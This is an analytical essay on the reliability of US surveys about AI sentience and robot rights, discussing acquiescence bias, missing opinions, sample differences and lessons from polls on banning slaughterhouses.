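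Only 6 percent of the Prolific users had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 47 percent of the national sample, and 36 percent were nonreligious, compared with 22 percent. Yet the researchers estimated that differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only 4.3 percent of the gap in results, or about 0.02 points. The other 0.41 points must have come from something they hadn't measured, so weighting the Prolific users more carefully would not reproduce the national result.

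Several studies recruited participants through Prolific, including the 2024 survey on subjective experience in AI. If the same gap applies to them, they understate how much Americans care about AI systems.

But the national sample isn't necessarily right. Its members scored higher on all six indexes that Pauketat and colleagues compared, which covered belief in AI minds, concern for AI, activism on its behalf, caution about developing it and fear of it. Higher scores on both concern and fear are odd, since the people who saw AI as threatening in the 2023 supplement tended to be less concerned for it. Perhaps more people in the national sample choose high ratings and agree with whatever they read. The published results can't confirm this, but surveys of this kind are vulnerable to it.

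### Agreeing with anything

Acquiescence, or agreeing by habit, can come from politeness or from wanting to finish a long questionnaire quickly. Anthis and colleagues gave AIMS respondents six answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Most of the statements about protecting AI favored protection, so anyone who agreed with them by habit counted as a supporter.

If a share *a* of respondents agrees with everything, and a share *p* of the remaining, sincere respondents supports legal rights, the survey will show agreement of *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. The review by Dreksler and colleagues cites Pew Research Center research in which 4 to 7 percent of people in opt-in online polls gave bogus answers that leaned positive. If 7 percent of AIMS respondents agreed with everything, the 37.7 percent support for legal rights for sentient AI in 2023 would mean that (37.7 − 7) / 93, or 33 percent,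 of the sincere respondents supported them.

The correction matters more for rare opinions. By the same calculation, the share who thought ChatGPT was sentient would fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent. AIMS may have fewer such respondents than other polls because it removes people who fail an attention check halfway through. But someone who reads each statement and then agrees with it anyway would still pass that check.

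In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 29.8 percent agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs is "one of the most important social issues in the world today". This result looks especially doubtful, because three in ten Americans seem very unlikely to put robots' welfare alongside war and poverty if they had to choose a handful of issues.

Acquiescence distorts comparisons between statements less, because it raises agreement with all of them. The gap between thinking it wrong to torture sentient AI and supporting legal rights for it is about 38 points among all respondents and would be about 41 among the sincere ones. Acquiescence also cannot easily explain why at least about a third of respondents both respected sentient AI and wanted to ban it, because about a third of respondents would have to agree with everything for acquiescence alone to produce that result.

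Researchers can use reversed statements to estimate how common acquiescence is, meaning the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. Suppose that 38 percent of one random group agree that sentient AI should have legal rights, and 70 percent of another agree that it should not. The total is 108 percent, so if everyone else agrees with exactly one of the statements, 8 percent would agree with whichever statement they were shown. AIMS included a few such pairs, such as one on supporting and opposing regulation that slows down AI development. Anthis and colleagues report that substantial majorities wanted to slow development down even after allowing for acquiescence. But to keep the survey from becoming too long, they didn't vary the wording systematically.

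Acquiescence could also affect the factor analyses. All 19 statements about rights in the RRR scale favor robots, so people who agree by habit will score high on all of them. This could help explain why the statements formed a single group, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the statements on responsibilities and capabilities are just as one-sided and formed separate groups.

### Having no opinion, or making one up

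AIMS respondents can choose "no opinion", but most surveys on AI offer no similar option. Only 11 percent of questions in the database behind the review had a "don't know" option.

The AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion, so the 37.7 percent who supported legal rights were probably only about 33 percent of all respondents. The summary of Anthis and colleagues' paper states that "38% supported legal rights for sentient AI" without mentioning the exclusion, so anyone who quotes it will probably overstate support by about five points.

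Other people have no opinion and answer anyway. The review describes a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 6 percent of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about a political candidate who didn't exist, and another 6 percent claimed to know "a fair amount".

People can also make up an answer on the spot without being dishonest. According to one theory in political science, which the review attributes to Zaller (1992), people answer survey questions by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at the time. A woman rating robots' property rights may think of a film about a friendly robot on Monday and of her brother, who lost his job to a machine, on Thursday. She would sincerely give two different answers.

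Average support can stay steady even if many people answer at random. Suppose that half of the public has firm views on legal rights for sentient AI, and a quarter of that half is in favor. The other half has no view and answers by coin toss. Every survey would find about 37.5 percent support, almost exactly what AIMS found in both 2021 and 2023, but two-thirds of those supporters would have answered by coin toss. The real share of people who answer at random is probably lower, but the two surveys can't show this because they questioned different people.

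Some answers in the main 2023 survey seem unstable. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8 percent of respondents chose "no", but only 10.0 percent chose the option that it would never happen when asked to guess how many years it would take. The second question had no "not sure" option, so unsure people had to guess, but this does not explain why someone who had ruled out sentient AI would name a date for it. Apparently at least 13.8 percent of respondents contradicted themselves within one questionnaire.

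People who think AI can never be sentient also have to imagine something they consider impossible. AIMS shows its definition of sentience on every page that uses the word, but rating legal rights for sentient AI may still be like rating legal rights for ghosts. Some of these people will answer as if sentient AI were possible, while others will disagree with the rights to reject the idea of sentient AI. If the whole group, 23.8 percent of respondents, disagreed for that reason, the overall support of 37.7 percent would amount to about half of everyone else (37.7 / 76.2). This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the figure could depend on how people respond to a premise they reject.

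Agreement is equally hard to interpret. Someone can believe that a sentient AI should have rights and still oppose rights for every AI system companies build, because nothing will convince her that any of them is sentient. The 37.7 percent figure therefore can't be used to predict how many people would support a law about real systems.

### How support for banning slaughterhouses fell

A surprising survey result can shrink considerably when researchers test it again, as surveys on animal farming show. According to Animal Charity Evaluators, the Sentience Institute and Ipsos surveyed 1,094 US adults in October 2017, and 33 percent supported a ban on animal farming. Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming* reports that 47 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although only about 1 percent of Americans identified as vegetarian.

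The two results are hard to reconcile. Closing all slaughterhouses would end nearly all meat production, yet it had 14 points more support than ending animal farming. A country with so few vegetarians is unlikely to have many people who want to give up meat but keep milk and eggs.

In 2018, a separate team asked about the ban again and also found 47 percent in favor, so the first result wasn't a fluke. But some supporters had not understood the question. When the team counted those supporters' answers as "no", support fell to about 34 percent.

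The researchers thought even this was too high. Illinois Extension (2018), the University of Illinois's public education service, reports that they blamed some of the earlier questions, such as one about "some discomfort with the way animals are used in the food industry". They expected different answers if the survey had started with statements about eating meat regularly or meat being healthy. But they added that most surveys, including their own, have this kind of bias, and that 34 percent was still very high.

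The Sentience Institute's researchers acknowledged these risks. They chose not to reverse many of the statements, to avoid confusing people, and said they might have been wrong about this and about the order of the questions.

The largest drop came in Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a preregistered experiment with 700 Americans. Support was 7.9 percent (confidence interval 4.3 to 14.0 percent) when respondents read animal welfare arguments for and against the ban and had to explain their reasoning. The interval is wide for 700 people, probably because only some of them answered this version. Rethink Priorities puts support in the earlier surveys at about 39 to 43 percent, not 47, probably because it counts people with no opinion in the total.

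Both the high and the low figures may reflect real attitudes. Many people dislike the thought of what happens in slaughterhouses and also like eating meat. A short statement about a ban may remind them mainly of slaughterhouses, while an argument about its consequences may remind them mainly that they like meat. Having to give reasons may also make people cautious, because the status quo is easier to defend. The lower figure is probably the better guide to a referendum, since voters would hear from both sides before deciding.

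Support for AI rights has not faced a comparable test. The AIMS statements resemble those on animal farming, and the same institute wrote them, so support for the stronger proposals could fall sharply if people read arguments against them. It might fall less than support for the slaughterhouse ban did, because most respondents eat meat and would lose something if the ban passed, while few would lose anything today if a hypothetical AI had legal rights. Support could also rise in some cases, as it did after people read the cards in Lima and colleagues' study, though those cards were mostly one-sided.

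### Robots on juries

A long scale can avoid some problems of a single question. Someone's answer about robots joining unions may depend on a film she saw last night, but this effect should mostly average out over 19 statements. If answers to any two statements had a correlation of 0.3, the reliability of the 19-statement average would be 19 × 0.3 / (1 + 18 × 0.3), or 0.89, by a standard formula in which 1 means no random error. Averaging doesn't remove acquiescence, because it pushes all 19 answers toward agreement.

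Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database rated the RRR scale at 85 percent because it met 11 of their 13 guidelines. For example, Mays, Cummings and Katz had described how they wrote and removed statements, and had tested the scale's reliability and validity. The reviewers left no comments, so readers can only infer why they failed the scale on the other two guidelines.

One failure was that the final statements don't match the researchers' definition of the concept. The aim quoted in the database was to measure "attitudes related to robot rights entitlement", but 11 of the 30 statements are about responsibilities or capabilities. One of these is that it is OK to create robots that can jump higher than people, and a person's answer to that has little to do with what robots are entitled to. Researchers who care only about rights can easily avoid this problem by reporting the 19 statements on rights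 separately.

The other failure was having fewer than ten respondents per statement in the initial set. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between every pair of statements. Thirty statements make 435 pairs, and the initial set had more than 30 before the researchers removed some. With too few people, some pairs will seem related by chance, and a group of statements found in one sample may not appear in the next. Ten people per statement is a rule of thumb, and a smaller sample can be enough when the statements in a group are closely related. The best check is to repeat the analysis with new respondents.

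The database also notes that the paper doesn't define the endpoints of the seven-point scale. Teams that reuse the scale have to decide whether 7 means "strongly agree" or something else, and those that decide differently will have trouble comparing their averages.

Even a flawless scale wouldn't necessarily measure what laws people want. One respondent may give the statement "Robots should be allowed to serve on juries" a 5 while imagining a robot that helps jurors check facts, and another may give it a 2 while imagining a jury of twelve robots. The two might well agree on any actual proposal. To have a policy preference, they would need to know which robots could serve, in which trials, whether a robot would take a citizen's seat, and whether the defendant could object.

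The scales also let respondents give a 6 to robot jurors, robot unions and robot citizenship without giving anything up or deciding which matters most. And two people can give robot jurors the lowest rating for opposite reasons. If one thinks robots are too stupid to judge a case and the other fears they would be clever enough to manipulate the human jurors, more capable robots might change the first person's mind but would make the second more worried.

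The jury statement is more useful for comparing people. If someone rates robot jurors, unions and citizenship higher than her neighbor does, she is probably more open to robots having a place in society. Researchers can then study whether people who are more open to this tend to be younger or know more about AI. But they can't tell from an average of 3 on the scale how someone would vote on any issue.

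### Saying yes to a petition

Anthis and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Spence, Edwards and Edwards that came closer to measuring political action. The researchers showed 167 undergraduates a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. Forty-six percent said they would sign, and it made no difference who had asked. Students were more willing if they found the petitioner credible, liked robots or had dealt with robots before.

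Anthis and colleagues call this a substantial amount of moral concern, but that may overstate it. The 46 percent is the share of students who said they would sign the petition, and people often fail to do what they say they will. Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political acts, and some people do it just to be polite. The experiment's title refers to "considering" the rights of robots, so the petition may have been fairly mild. The students were also not a random sample of the public, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.6 points.

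Harder forms of action attract less support. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 35.6 percent would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AI, which is a much weaker commitment than going. Similarly, the review by Dreksler and colleagues cites evidence that people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI products themselves than to support policies that allow them.

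Anthis and colleagues reply that opinions are worth studying even when they don't predict what people do. Published polls can influence how others vote, and people can change their friends' minds by sharing their views. People often want policy to follow their opinions rather than their habits. Many vote to make recycling compulsory even though few recycled before it was required, and most people worry about online privacy but do little to protect it.

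Respondents' failure to act on their survey answers is not a good reason to dismiss those answers, because a person can reasonably support a law that binds everyone while doing nothing on her own. A factory owner may want strict limits on pollution but not install expensive filters until his competitors have to. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot all day could support welfare standards for AI without being a hypocrite.

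The reply doesn't help when people have no settled opinion. The problem with support for the slaughterhouse ban was that many supporters changed their minds once they understood the ban or had heard the arguments, not that they kept eating meat. If polls can influence laws, it matters even more whether respondents would keep their opinions after a short discussion.

### Better measurements

The simplest way to make the answers easier to interpret is to randomize the wording. Some people would rate "Sentient AI should have legal rights", others would rate the opposite statement, and a third group would choose which of the two is closer to their view. This would measure acquiescence directly. Showing the word "sentient" to only a random subset of respondents would also show its effect without the other differences that arise when comparing two surveys.

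Such experiments need about 1,570 people per wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two wordings. With a typical AIMS sample of 1,100 split in half, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

Questions should also make people choose between things they value, for example by asking about the AI that refuses a repair at the water plant. A question on pay could ask whether respondents would accept a higher price for a chatbot that keeps its earnings. To measure how much people care about AI welfare, a survey could ask them to divide $100 among several causes, including AI welfare.

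Adding a personal commitment to a survey statement can change how people respond. In a 2019 survey on slaughterhouses, by an informal tally, 26 percent of one group agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", 37 percent disagreed and 37 percent had no opinion. For another group, the statement added "and will stop eating meat". In that group, 18 percent agreed, 58 percent disagreed and 24 percent had no opinion. The added commitment seems to have turned more undecided people than supporters into opponents.

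Interviewing the same people twice would show how many have a stable view. People who choose at random between two answers will switch half the time, so if 15 percent of respondents switched sides within a few weeks, up to about 30 percent may have been guessing. A few will have changed their minds, but a short interval keeps that number low. So far, the Sentience Institute has instead excluded earlier participants from later surveys, which makes sense for tracking the public as a whole.

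Probability samples would deal with the doubts about Mechanical Turk, Prolific and commercial panels. Researchers can invite people at randomly chosen addresses, including those who would never look for paid surveys, and lend a tablet to anyone without internet access. Many will still refuse, so the results would still need weighting. This method also costs far more per person, especially for a survey as long as the 2021 AIMS survey, which had 86 questions. A cheaper option is to buy space for five or six questions in an existing probability survey and put the same questions to Prolific users in the same week. Researchers would then know how far each of the cheaper samples is off, and in which direction.
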